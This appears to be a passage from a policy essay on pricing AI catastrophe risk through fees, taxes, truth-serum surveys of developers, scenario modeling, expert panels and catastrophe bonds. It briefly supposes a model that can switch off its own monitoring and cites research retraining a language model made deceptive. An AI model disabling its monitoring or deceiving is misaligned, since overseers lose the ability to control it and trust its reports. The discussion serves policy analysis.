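One reader who replied to *Apocalypse insurance* worked out a rough price. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, put the risk of an AI apocalypse before 2100 at 0.38 percent. The reader valued the world at 20 times its annual output and divided the expected loss into 77 equal yearly payments. World output is about $100 trillion, so the price is $2,000 trillion × 0.0038 ÷ 77, or roughly $100 billion a year for all AI companies together. Anthropic's September cash and November proceeds would cover the whole industry's bill for just over two years.

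The reader thought this estimate was far too low because it ignores the value of human life. Valuing each of 8 billion lives at $10 million gives about $3.9 trillion a year, though applying an American figure to the whole world is questionable. The reader also noted that anyone whose actions had a 1-in-25-million chance of destroying the world would owe $1 million a year, and was unsure whether that was absurd or fair.

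Another reader objected that a payment made in advance is not insurance, which is true but does not matter if the purpose is deterrence. His more serious objection was that nobody has an objective probability on which to base the fee. A tenfold error in the probability means a tenfold error in the fee. He also said that he would currently accept a 16 percent chance of death for $1 million, but that if he had $50 million he would not accept that risk for any sum. The $10 million figure comes from decisions about small risks, so it may greatly understate the harm when the risk is large. If the risk of extinction were 16 percent, a ban would make more sense than a fee.

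The reader who calculated the $100 billion also worried about forbidding something with a 0.38 percent chance of destroying the world and a 99 percent chance of creating a utopia. A tax on harm leaves out benefits that a developer cannot charge for. But if developers could deduct those benefits, they could cancel almost any fee by promising a wonderful future. The same reader pointed out that a company might offer humanity an extra 1 percent of the universe instead of paying cash.

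The government could subtract a fixed amount from the premium, as in the worked example, to keep the incentive without the enormous bill. If the industry owed $100 billion minus a fixed $90 billion, reducing the risk by a tenth would still save it $10 billion. However, companies could then afford to train models whose dangers outweigh their benefits, which Soares wanted to prevent.

### What the state can measure

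Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a corrective tax needs a base that the authorities can verify, that closely tracks the harm, and that the taxpayer can reduce. Electricity, compute and tokens (the fragments of text that AI companies bill customers for) are fairly easy to count but only loosely related to catastrophic risk. The fee ought to track expected harm, but Faivre and Cen consider low-probability events difficult to quantify in advance.

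Even quantities that are easy to count can make poor tax bases. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) acknowledges that tokens are not a standard unit. The possible Pigouvian taxes listed in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) include one on the number of calculations each company performs, but its purpose is to penalize inefficiency, not danger. Faivre and Cen warn that developers would restructure their work to stay just below any threshold for compute or model size. They also ask whether a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model (trains it further for a particular use) counts as a developer. If not, it could remove the model's safeguards with little additional compute and pay nothing.

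Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax on unusually high profits may be appropriate for the risks from large models. This avoids measuring risk, but they concede that it does not price particular harms. In the worked example, it would behave much like the flat fee, because making the model safer would not by itself reduce what the developer owes.

They also discuss lower taxes for developers whose systems score well on safety benchmarks, and warn that companies might pass the tests while doing little to reduce the underlying risk. If the developer in the worked example could earn the full $450 million fee reduction by spending $50 million on training its model to pass the tests, it would gain $400 million a year, compared with $200 million from the real safety measures.

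### Developers that move abroad

A developer can also avoid the fee by leaving the country. In the worked example, a developer that stays and adopts the safety measures bears costs of $1.8 billion a year: $1.05 billion for the fee, $350 million for its own expected loss and $400 million for safety. If it could move to a country with no fee, and courts at home could still reach its $50 billion of assets, it would skip the safety measures and expect to lose $500 million a year. It would therefore leave if moving cost less than $1.3 billion a year. Its home country would lose the revenue and face a higher risk of catastrophe, since a failure in widely used software can easily cross borders. Subtracting a fixed $1 billion from the annual fee would reduce the advantage of leaving to $300 million a year without weakening the reward for safety.

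Faivre and Cen point out that companies can move data centers, training and reported profits to countries with lower taxes, and that coordination between countries would limit this. Customers are harder to move, so *Position* recommends collecting token taxes where people use the tokens, with cloud computing companies calculating the amount owed and reporting it to the government.

A risk-priced fee could work similarly if the rate differed between developers. For a developer with $20 billion of American sales, the fee in the example would be 7.5 percent of sales without the safety measures and 5.25 percent with them. The developer would still owe the fee if it moved its headquarters but kept its American customers. Developers might raise prices to pass on the fee, but riskier ones would have to raise them more, which would help safer ones win customers.

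A charge on sales would miss dangers that arise before a model has customers, such as an accident with a model used only internally. Faivre and Cen favor taxing close to production when harm is hard to reverse, which supports Trout's plan to charge for each training run. A government could charge domestic developers before they train a model and foreign developers before they sell access to one. A foreign developer with no sales in the country would still pay nothing, however dangerous its models were.

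## Getting honest risk estimates from developers

Setting a fee equal to expected harm requires estimating the probability of each catastrophe, and many of the people best placed to do this work for the companies that would pay the fee. The AI Disaster Insurance Program surveys both developers and outside experts, and uses the Bayesian Truth Serum to make honest answers profitable. Trout has since called forecasting these losses "the critical challenge to making a good backstop", and he expects modified versions of existing methods to be part of the solution.

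### Forecasts that nobody can check

The usual way to reward honest forecasts is with a scoring rule, a formula that compares each forecast with what happened. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives an event probability *p* scores ln(*p*) if it happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. Forecasters can expect their highest average score when they state the probability they believe.

Suppose a developer believes its model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this year but reports 0.1 percent. If the catastrophe happens, its score under the scoring rule is 2.3 points lower than if it had reported honestly. If nothing happens, its score is 0.009 points higher. Honest reporting still gives the better score on average, but the developer gains from underreporting in 99 years out of 100. It faces the large penalty only when it already owes $200 billion in damages and may be bankrupt,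 so a judgment-proof developer can ignore the scoring rule for the same reason it ignores the damages. Nobody could collect the penalty after human extinction.

Some forecasts can never be checked. If the agency asks how dangerous a model of a certain size would be, and the resulting fee deters everyone from training one, there is no outcome to score the forecast against. Goel, Reeves and Pennock set three goals for pooling expert opinion: honest answers, more weight for better-informed experts, and no need to observe the true outcome. They found that scoring rules, prediction markets and the Bayesian Truth Serum each meet only some of these goals. The truth serum is attractive here because it doesn't need an outcome.

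### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec of MIT published the Bayesian Truth Serum in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the respondents will choose each possible answer. Everyone who chooses answer *k* receives the same information score:

*information score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ)*

Here *x̄ₖ* is the share of respondents who chose the answer, and *ȳₖ* is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted (the *n*th root of the product of *n* predictions). The score is positive if the answer is more common than predicted. Each respondent also receives a score for the accuracy of their own predictions *yₖ*:

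*prediction score = α · Σ x̄ₖ · ln(yₖ / x̄ₖ)*

The sum runs over all possible answers, and the organizer chooses the weight *α*, which must be above zero. A perfect prediction scores zero and any other prediction scores less. If *α* is 1, the respondents' total scores add up to zero.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, use a survey about cheating on taxes to explain why a surprisingly common answer should be an honest one. People who exaggerate their deductions give higher estimates of how common exaggeration is than honest taxpayers do, because they treat their own behavior as evidence about everyone else's.

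The same reasoning applies to beliefs about risk. Suppose the agency offers two answers for the yearly probability of a catastrophe, "1%" and "0.1%". Experts who privately favor 1 percent expect 35 percent of respondents to answer "1%", while experts who favor 0.1 percent expect only 15 percent to do so. The first group therefore expects "1%" to receive 35 percent of the answers, compared with an average prediction of about 20 percent. The second group expects "0.1%" to receive 85 percent, compared with an average prediction of about 82 percent. Both groups expect their honest answer to be surprisingly common, meaning more common than the average prediction, even though the first group expects to be in the minority.

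Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can raise their expected score by lying if everyone else is honest. His proof assumes that respondents start from a common prior (the same initial beliefs) and update it correctly on their private evidence. It also assumes enough respondents that no single answer noticeably shifts the shares. Weaver and Prelec doubted that real surveys meet these conditions. They wrote that a belief that predates a person's own opinion "probably has little psychological reality", and that people who agree on an answer often make quite different predictions.

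Even if every assumption holds, the truth serum only reveals what respondents believe. If the experts share a mistaken view of AI, the agency will set the wrong fee based on their honest answers.

### The price of an honest answer

Suppose 100 people take the survey and the agency uses their average answer to set the fee. The group predicts that 20 people will answer "1%" and 80 will answer "0.1%", but 30 answer "1%" and 70 answer "0.1%". The information scores are ln(30/20) = 0.405 for "1%" and ln(70/80) = −0.134 for "0.1%".

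The average answer is 0.37 percent. If the state might have to pay $150 billion, the fee is $555 million a year. A developer that believes the risk is 1 percent but answers 0.1 percent lowers the average by 0.009 percentage points and the fee by $13.5 million. Lying also lowers its score by 0.539 points, so each point must be worth about $25 million to offset the saving. This assumes the developer foresaw how much lying would lower its score. If it expected to lose only 0.1 points, each point would have to be worth $135 million.

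The prediction scores in this example average −0.028, so with *α* equal to 1, respondents who answered "0.1%" score about −0.162 points each. At $25 million a point, each of these seventy respondents owes about $4 million, and the other thirty collect about $9.4 million each. Many of those who owe money answered honestly, since honesty maximizes a respondent's expected score but doesn't guarantee a positive one. The scheme costs the government nothing, but no university researcher could afford to take part. To guarantee that nobody lost money, the government would have to pay all 100 respondents an extra $4 million each, or about $400 million for one question in one year.

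A cheaper solution is to use different rates for developers and independent experts. Multiplying one person's scores by a constant does not change which answer is best for that person. Developers have a motive to lie and enough money to pay large penalties, so they could face $25 million a point while experts faced $10,000. An expert with a score of −0.162 would then owe $1,620, which an ordinary attendance fee would cover. A frontier developer with the same score would owe about $4 million, which it could easily pay.

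The formula also allows infinite losses, because anyone who predicts that nobody will choose an answer scores minus infinity if somebody does. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, a 2026 paper that uses the truth serum to train language models, keeps predictions away from 0 and 1 for this reason. If the agency required every predicted share to be at least 1 percent, a developer that predicted 1 percent for the answer "1%" would lose 0.78 points in the example, or about $19 million.

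Lying becomes harder to deter in the second year. Prelec found that the reward for honesty shrinks toward zero when respondents already know how others answered, as *Mitigating LLM sycophancy* points out. Trout would therefore bar participants from surveying experts just before the government does, but the published fee still reveals last year's average. Suppose everyone knows that 30 percent answered "1%" last year and predicts the same share again, and the actual share is 31 percent. The gap between the two information scores is then only 0.047, so a point must be worth about $286 million to deter the same lie.

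### Trout's defenses against lying

Developers have a reason to understate the risk and can expect their rivals to do the same, which undermines the equilibrium. Trout suggests offering larger payouts and drawing the vast majority of respondents from experts with no conflict of interest. If five of the 100 respondents are developers and all five answer "0.1%" instead of "1%", the fee falls by $67.5 million, or 12 percent, which a regulator might accept.

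Outvoting limits the influence of honest developers just as much. Suppose that only the five developers have seen test results that point to a 1 percent risk, and the 95 outside experts all answer 0.1 percent. The average is 0.145 percent and the fee is $217.5 million, although the developers' own estimate implies a fee of $1.5 billion. Trout included developers in the survey because of what they know, and outvoting them discards most of that knowledge. Giving their answers more weight would again let them shift the fee by lying.

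Trout also suggests ignoring a developer's answer when calculating its own fee. The developer then gains nothing by understating the risk, but its answer still affects its rivals' fees. If it answered 1% when it believed the risk was 0.1%, it would raise each rival's fee by about $14 million, or $55 million in total for four rivals. Trout welcomes some temptation to exaggerate because it makes a pact to keep everyone's answers low harder to sustain. But exaggerated answers still aren't honest, and inflated fees could stop developers from training worthwhile models.

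Ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee also conflicts with the need to charge each developer for its particular safeguards. If one company's safeguards fail in internal testing, its employees may be the only people who know. Their answer would count toward every other developer's fee but not toward their own company's, which it should change most.

Trout would fine collusion heavily and give modest rewards to whistleblowers. Suppose five developers believe the risk is 1 percent but agree to answer "0.1%". Under the rule that ignores each company's own answer, each developer's fee depends only on the other four answers, so the agreement saves each developer about $55 million a year. If investigators catch one such agreement in ten, each developer's fine must exceed $550 million to remove the profit. Investigators would also need evidence of the agreement itself, since any developer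 can claim that it believes the lower figure. Five companies that answer the same survey every year might be able to collude without meeting, because they could see from the published fees whether the others had kept their answers low. An employee who reported an agreement could lose a well-paid job and valuable shares, so a modest reward may be too small.

### Comparing reports with those of peers

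The truth serum is one of a family of methods called peer prediction. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed an early version that requires no predictions from respondents, but the organizer must know in advance how strongly different people's evidence tends to agree.

Suppose two engineers each run a different safety test on the same model. The agency knows that the second test has a 60 percent chance of being alarming if the first was alarming, and a 20 percent chance if the first was reassuring. It therefore treats a report of "alarming" from the first engineer as a 60 percent forecast that the second will also report "alarming", and a report of "reassuring" as a 20 percent forecast. It scores these forecasts with the logarithmic rule. If the first engineer's result is alarming, an honest report earns −0.67 points on average and a false "reassuring"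 earns −1.05. The first engineer therefore scores better on average by being honest, even if no catastrophe ever occurs, as long as the second engineer is honest.

But the engineers can score higher by always reporting "reassuring", whatever their tests show. Each then scores ln(0.8), or −0.22, which is higher than the average score for honest reporting after either test result, and neither can gain by being the only one to report "alarming". *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a study of AI tools for economic theory, notes that such uninformative equilibria can score at least as well as honesty. This one would especially attract developers because it would also lower their fees.

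The truth serum has a similar weakness. If all 100 respondents answer "0.1%" but predict that 20 will answer "1%", each earns an information score of ln(100/80) = 0.223. With *α* equal to 1, the penalty for inaccurate predictions cancels that score, so the respondents lose nothing by giving a useless answer. With a lower *α*, each respondent's total score is positive.

Later "multi-task" methods ask two people several questions and reward them based on how much more often their answers to the same question match than their answers to different questions. Two engineers who always report "reassuring" match equally often in both cases, so they earn nothing. These methods work best with many similar questions, such as those about the results of hundreds of comparable tests. Questions about an engineered pandemic and the collapse of a power grid are not similar enough.

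The truth serum can also fail when there are few respondents. In 2012 Jens Witkowski and David Parkes gave an example with three respondents in which it stopped rewarding honesty, and they developed a version for small groups. That version would suit an industry with only a few frontier developers, but it still requires a common prior. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) found in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that existing methods can fail if a respondent does not value each extra point equally, because honest answers maximize only the expected score. A researcher who fears a $4 million loss might choose the answer with the least variable score instead of the honest one. Their mechanism keeps honesty attractive for a wide range of attitudes to risk, but they proved this only for questions where each person's evidence takes one of two values.

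The most serious difficulty for all these methods is evidence that only one developer holds. *Theorist Toolbox* explains that peer prediction works only if a respondent's private evidence is related to the peer answers used for scoring. Suppose a developer discovers that its new model can switch off its own monitoring. It raises its estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent, but it has no reason to expect different answers from experts who don't know about the discovery. It therefore expects no better score for reporting 1 percent than before, and the $13.5 million saving gives it a reason to keep reporting 0.1 percent.

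The agency could avoid this problem by surveying several employees who have seen the same evidence. If outsiders predict 20 answers of "1%" and the survey gets 30, that answer is surprisingly common. The employees would need protection from their employer, but Weaver and Prelec point out that anonymity is difficult when payments depend on each person's answers.

### Experiments with the truth serum

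Weaver and Prelec tested the method by asking people which brands, historical figures and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items were made up, so anyone who claimed to recognize one was lying, careless or mistaken. The participants did not know this. In the first experiment, with 133 people, the researchers promised $25 to the third of the treatment group with the highest truth-serum scores and gave the same prize to a random third of the control group. Some participants in both groups also received 10 cents for each item they claimed to recognize, which gave them a reason to lie.

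The second experiment tested 117 students online. The truth-serum group earned money according to the score for each answer, and some participants could earn 25 cents for each item they claimed to recognize. The table shows how often people claimed to recognize invented items.

| Payment | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No special incentive | 20% | 24% |
| Reward for claiming recognition | 42% | 55% |
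| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Truth serum and reward for claiming recognition | 14% | 16% |

The bottom row is the closest match to a developer that could lower its fee by lying, and there the truth serum removed nearly all the extra lying. But Weaver and Prelec deliberately made honesty pay more than lying. In the first experiment, an honest participant had a one-in-three chance of $25, worth $8.33 on average, while claiming every item would have earned about $4.17 more than an honest answer. If developers needed the same two-to-one ratio, a point in the fee survey would have to be worth about $50 million.

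Three smaller experiments supported the method. When 27 people received score-based payments without explanation, they claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on. Among 70 people who had a reason to exaggerate, those paid using the truth serum claimed 21 percent of the invented items, compared with 52 percent for those who had signed an honesty oath. In the last experiment, 114 people voted on whether to donate $4 each to an arts agency. 44 percent favored donating when the vote was binding, compared with 76 percent when it was hypothetical. Using the truth serum lowered the hypothetical figure to 47 percent.

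Professionals also seem to admit more under the truth serum. In *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed over 2,000 psychologists about dubious methods in their own research. Incentives for honesty increased admissions, especially of practices that the psychologists considered harder to defend. But the psychologists answered anonymously, and the agency must know which developer gave each answer so that it can ignore that answer when setting the developer's fee.

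Later tests have gone less well. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen tried to replicate an earlier finding that the method changed people's answers to questions about philosophy and psychology. They divided 706 participants into four groups: the truth serum, ordinary payment, ordinary payment plus a bonus, and a version that asked for predictions without a bonus. Answers under the truth serum did not differ from those under ordinary payment by a statistically significant amount on any of seven questions, although one difference very narrowly missed the threshold. They considered this a failed replication but did not rule out smaller effects.

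People have little reason to lie about the philosophy of free will, so that result is weak evidence about respondents who have a reason to. Consistent with this, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022), in *Incentives in surveys*, found that the truth serum made no difference when answers about health and happiness were already of good quality. It did reduce bias in the well-being questions when the researchers filled in default answers to skew responses.

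*Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025) presents a bigger challenge because it used sensitive questions, which people do have a reason to lie about. Neville and Williams randomly assigned 877 participants to ordinary payment, the truth serum, or the truth serum with part of the bonus paid halfway through. They predicted that the truth serum would make participants agree more often with socially undesirable statements, but participants agreed less often, and the early payment did not help. Neville and Williams concluded that this casts "serious doubt" on the method.

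Their study had no invented items to identify false answers. The truth serum might have made people answer more carefully, which might have led them to agree with fewer undesirable statements. Even so, the researchers made their prediction in advance, and it failed. Trout's 2024 statement that the available studies matched the theory, though more tests were needed, no longer fits the evidence.

Another concern is that participants in these experiments did not know the formula. Weaver and Prelec told people only that honesty would score better, and warned that a full explanation might encourage attempts to game the method. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) tested a related problem with a scoring rule designed to make honesty optimal. Participants knew the correct probability, yet when the researchers explained the incentives clearly, more than 40 percent of the reports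 were wrong and only 15 percent of people consistently told the truth. People were most truthful when the researchers withheld the numbers describing the incentives. A government could hardly hide the formula behind a compulsory fee, and developers would hire specialists to study it.

Independent experts might not need such elaborate incentives. In an online experiment with 2,428 people, Friedman, Oh and Webb (2025) found that a bonus intended to inspire goodwill toward the researcher modestly improved the accuracy and consistency of survey answers.

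Recent tests on language models are more encouraging. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) scored a model's answer by how much it helped a second, often much weaker, model predict a third model's answer. The score is ln Pr(*third answer* | *first answer*) − ln Pr(*third answer*). They used it to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. The retraining recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even when the model calculating the scores had only 0.135 billion parameters.

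They also compared peer prediction with the common practice of asking one model to grade another. The graders did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with size differences of more than 100 times. This is promising for an agency that understands AI less well than the companies it charges. But these models had no fee to reduce, and their training rewarded only the score.

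Qiu and colleagues call the assumption of a common prior the biggest barrier to practical use. They proved that a large, diverse pool of participants and scorers can make up for differing priors, provided the differences are bounded. Their formula for a large enough pool depends on how much people disagree and how much gain from lying the organizer will tolerate. It gives about 630 participants and 630 scorers for a question with two possible answers, fairly mild disagreement (a combined value of 1 for the two measures in the formula), a tolerated gain of 0.1 points and 95 percent confidence. A smaller pool might work, but the proof does not guarantee that a handful of developers would be enough.

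### Letting developers choose their retention

A developer's choice of cover can also reveal its estimate of its own risk. Suppose the state offers one policy with a retention of $50 billion and another with a retention of $20 billion and a higher premium. Under the first, the developer pays up to $30 billion more after a catastrophe. That costs a developer with a 0.1 percent yearly risk $30 million a year on average, and one with a 1 percent risk $300 million. If the high-retention policy is $150 million a year cheaper, the safer developer takes it and the riskier one does not. The choice shows whether the developer puts its own risk above or below 0.5 percent, even if it has no peers and no catastrophe has occurred.

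However, the state can't use such a menu to charge both developers their full expected harm. Its expected payout is $150 million a year for the safer developer with a $50 billion retention, and $1.8 billion for the riskier one with a $20 billion retention. If it charges those amounts as premiums, the riskier developer will choose the safer one's policy, because doing so lowers its expected yearly cost, including the losses it bears itself, from $2 billion to $650 million. To prevent this without charging the safer developer more, the state must cut the riskier developer's premium to $450 million, a quarter of the expected payout.

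Changing the retention does not solve the problem. Let *L* be the total loss, *K* the safer developer's retention, *q* its yearly probability of a catastrophe and *r* the riskier developer's higher probability. If premiums equal expected payouts, the riskier developer's expected yearly cost is *r·L* under its own policy and *q·(L − K) + r·K* under the safer developer's. The safer developer's policy costs it less whenever *K* is less than *L*. The riskier developer will therefore pretend to be safe unless the safer one bears the whole $200 billion loss, which would leave the safer one with no indemnity.

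This calculation assumes that developers care only about average costs. A developer that fears ruin will pay extra for a low retention, so the state can charge the riskier developer more. Limited assets have the opposite effect. A developer that owns only $20 billion loses the same amount under either policy, so it will choose the one with the lower premium however dangerous its model is.

A menu could still help the agency check survey answers. A developer that reports a 0.1 percent risk but pays an extra $150 million to avoid a retention with an expected cost of $30 million at that risk has probably understated the risk. The check would work less well once developers noticed that the agency was using their choices to set later fees, because some would then accept the high retention just to look safe.

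### Penalties for false disclosure

Facts about a model are easier to verify than a probability estimate. The law could require developers to hand over test results, records of failed safeguards and reports of near misses, and punish them for lying or leaving things out. In the earlier example, a developer that hid the failure of its safety measures would save $450 million a year in fees. If audits catch a quarter of such lies, a fine above $1.8 billion makes hiding the failure unprofitable. A rich developer can pay a fine that large, and it would be due when an auditor finds the lie, whether or not a catastrophe has occurred.

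The penalty for misreporting has to apply to facts, because a court would struggle to prove that a developer did not believe its own risk estimate of 0.1 percent. A developer might also avoid a test if it would have to report a bad result, so the law would have to specify which tests are compulsory. Private insurers can refuse to pay customers who misdescribed their risk, but if the state did the same, victims would go unpaid because of the developer's lie. It would be better for the state to pay the victims and recover the money from the developer. With verified facts, the agency could ask independent experts to estimate the risk and would not need the developers' estimates.

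## Setting the premium with agencies, expert panels and markets

If a state stops asking developers how dangerous their models are, it still has to estimate the size and probability of each possible catastrophe. Government agencies already have a way to estimate the size of disasters that have never happened.

### Scenario modeling

Every year the US Treasury devises a hypothetical terrorist attack and requires insurers to calculate their losses from it. The exercise, called a data call, supports the federal program that shares terrorism losses with insurers. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) explains that terrorism has produced too few large losses for insurers to price it from past claims.

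The US Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes a hypothetical two-part attack. Terrorists seize a cargo jet leaving Dulles airport and blow it up over a cluster of data centers in Ashburn, Virginia, damaging every building within 500 meters. At the same time, malware disables a large cloud computing provider across the country, and service returns in stages over a week. Each insurer works out which of its policies would pay, then divides the loss among its customers, itself, its reinsurers and the government.

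The insurers' answers add up to about $1.6 billion for property damage and workers' injuries and $12.9 billion for the cloud failure. The cloud figure is probably too high for any single failure, because Treasury told each insurer to assume the attack hit whichever cloud provider would cost that insurer the most.

Insurers with at least $10 million in relevant premiums must participate. The US Treasury estimates that the 2026 response rate, measured by premiums, was at least 99.7 percent among larger insurers and 74.1 percent among small ones. Small insurers do not have to model the attack.

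In August 2026, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit proposed a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. They point out that existing war games about AI do not produce systematic loss estimates, whereas insurers employ people to make them. Requiring insurers to take part also brings in far more of them. More than 700 companies, by one estimate, took part in the 2017 terrorism data call, compared with 57 in a 2023 exercise at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

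An AI catastrophe might spread around the world or set off further catastrophes, which would make it much harder to model than an explosion in Virginia. Carpenter and colleagues agree, but argue that the damage from an AI-assisted bioweapon or cyberattack would resemble damage that insurers already have to consider. Modelers have also estimated losses on this scale before. Carpenter and colleagues cite a modeled attack on nuclear power plants that would cost more than $240 billion, and the US Treasury cites models of nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attacks with losses of up to $625 billion.

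Trout and colleagues suggest that, as a smaller first step, Treasury could base one of its existing data calls on an attack that uses AI. This would draw insurers' attention to the subject but leave out accidents, such as a developer losing control of a model.

An AI version would also have to count losses that the terrorism exercise omits. Treasury tells insurers to ignore legal liability because it is hard to predict whom victims would sue and for how much, but an indemnity for AI developers would pay those damages. Insurers also count only losses that their policies cover, though for the 2026 scenario they must assume that exclusions for critical infrastructure do not apply. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe might be uninsured.

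Treasury asks what the attack would cost but not how likely it is, so even a perfect answer would supply only one of the two estimates needed to set a premium. An insurer that assumes an event has happened will report the same loss however unlikely the event is. Its answer therefore won't give less weight to the least plausible catastrophes, which Carpenter and colleagues think underwriting discipline would do.

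Some catastrophe models include probabilities. Trout and colleagues want models of AI catastrophes to estimate, for example, the 1-in-250-year loss, which has a 0.4 percent chance of being reached or exceeded in any year. A hurricane modeler can base such a figure on weather records, but someone modeling AI catastrophes would have to assume how often they occur.

### Rating each developer

Safety tests and audits could show which developers are more dangerous than others, even if nobody knows the exact risk. Suppose that *p* is the estimated yearly probability of a catastrophe for an average developer and that auditors give developer *i* a relative risk rating *rᵢ*, with 1 as the average. With a total loss *L* and a retention *K*, its fee would be

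*Fᵢ = rᵢ · p · (L − K)*

In the earlier example, with a $200 billion loss, a $50 billion retention and a 1 percent yearly risk, an average developer pays $1.5 billion. A rating of 0.7 lowers the fee to $1.05 billion, a large enough saving to make the safety measures worth buying.

Insurers already use ratings like this. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25 percent for excellent security. A 25 percent discount on a $1.5 billion fee would be $375 million, more than the $250 million reduction needed in the example.

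For AI, Trout and colleagues would use two kinds of test. Performance evaluations measure how often a system fails under the conditions it is likely to meet, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break the system, shows how bad a failure could be. They would repeat the tests regularly because models and attack methods change from month to month. Their pricing method is meant mainly for businesses that use AI agents, whose failures are common enough to be counted.

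Catastrophic failures may be too rare for tests to detect. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a dangerous failure, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A model that handles 100 million similar requests a day could still fail 30,000 times daily. Testers would also need to know how many of those failures would lead to a catastrophe, and there are no past AI catastrophes to learn this from. A cyber insurer can check its discounts against thousands of claims, but an agency rating frontier developers could not tell whether a score of 0.7 meant 30 percent less risk.

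Developers that choose and pay their own auditors can favor lenient ones, a familiar problem with credit ratings. The state could assign auditors by rotation and forbid them to sell consulting services to the companies they rate.

### Expert panels

An expert panel can estimate the probability of a catastrophe without past ones to draw on, and excluding developers from the panel removes the most obvious motive to lie. But independent experts disagree enormously about AI risk.

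The Forecasting Research Institute compared specialists with superforecasters in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median AI specialist gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13 percent. For human extinction caused by AI, the specialists' median was 3 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. The $100 billion annual bill for extinction risk calculated earlier uses the superforecasters' figure. Using the specialists' figure would raise the bill to about $780 billion.

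The participants made these forecasts before the release of ChatGPT, so the estimates may be out of date, but the disagreement persisted. For a later study, the institute chose 22 people because they disagreed strongly about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12 percent. This gap is wider than it would be on an ordinary panel because of how the participants were chosen, but they were well informed and had discussed the question at length.

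A tenfold disagreement can easily reverse a developer's decision. The table uses the same example, in which the safety measures cost $400 million a year and reduce the risk by 30 percent. The assumptions are that the developer knows the true risk and that adopting the measures lowers the fee by 30 percent.

| True yearly risk | Risk used to set the fee | Fee without the measures | Developer's yearly saving from the measures | Does it buy them? | Value of the measures to society |
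|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | $1.5 billion | $600 million | Yes | $600 million |
| 1% | 0.1% | $150 million | $195 million | No | $600 million |
| 0.1% | 1% | $1.5 billion | $465 million | Yes | $60 million |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | $150 million | $60 million | No | $60 million |

If the state underestimates the risk, society misses out on measures worth $200 million a year more than they cost. If the state overestimates it, the developer wastes $340 million a year by spending $400 million on measures worth $60 million, and might abandon a useful model. Choosing the panel's highest estimate is therefore not necessarily cautious.

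The method of averaging matters almost as much. If half the panel says 1 percent and half says 0.1 percent, the arithmetic mean is 0.55 percent and the fee is $825 million. The geometric mean, which forecasters often use to reduce the influence of extreme answers, is 0.32 percent and gives a fee of about $474 million. If officials think each half is equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean is correct, because the expected payout rises in proportion to the probability. Even with the arithmetic mean, adopting the measures would lower the developer's fee by only $247.5 million. If the true risk were 1 percent, that would be slightly too little to persuade the developer to adopt them.

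A good forecasting record only partly solves the problem. Someone who predicts elections and economic data accurately has shown skill at questions that are answered within a few years. It would take a very long record to show that the same person can tell a 1-in-1,000 risk from a 1-in-100 risk.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors who stand to lose money have a strong reason to estimate the risk carefully. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), by Reti and Weil, proposes that frontier developers issue catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes.

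A separate legal entity would hold the investors' money in safe assets and use it to pay damages if a specified AI catastrophe occurred. The developer would pay the investors a yearly coupon for taking the risk.

Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose 2 percent of their money a year on average. They also expect investors to demand an extra return of four to six times the expected loss, because the risk is new and hard to model. The coupon is therefore

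*2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%*

If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would be a small fraction of the $150 billion the state might owe in the example.

The bonds might still be a useful source of prices, but only if the state can separate the expected loss from the extra return investors demand. A 12 percent coupon implies an expected loss of 4 percent if the extra return is twice the expected loss, and about 1.7 percent if it is six times. Reti and Weil report that the multiple on past catastrophe bonds has ranged from roughly two to five, so the state cannot tell from past bonds which figure to use.

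The extra return can also change while the risk stays the same. An AI catastrophe would probably lower AI companies' share prices, so bondholders could lose money just as their other investments were losing value. If investors became more worried about this and raised the multiple from four to six, the coupon would rise from 10 to 14 percent. A state that tied its premium to the coupon would then charge every developer 40 percent more for the same risk.

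Passing the full extra return on to developers would also distort their decisions. With a multiple of five, a bond costs six times its expected loss. If the state charged six times its expected payout, the $1.5 billion fee would become $9 billion, and safety measures that cut the risk by 30 percent would save the developer $2.85 billion a year, although they are worth only $600 million to society. Because taxpayers would have to pay at a bad time, the state could justify charging something extra, but it would have to calculate the amount itself.

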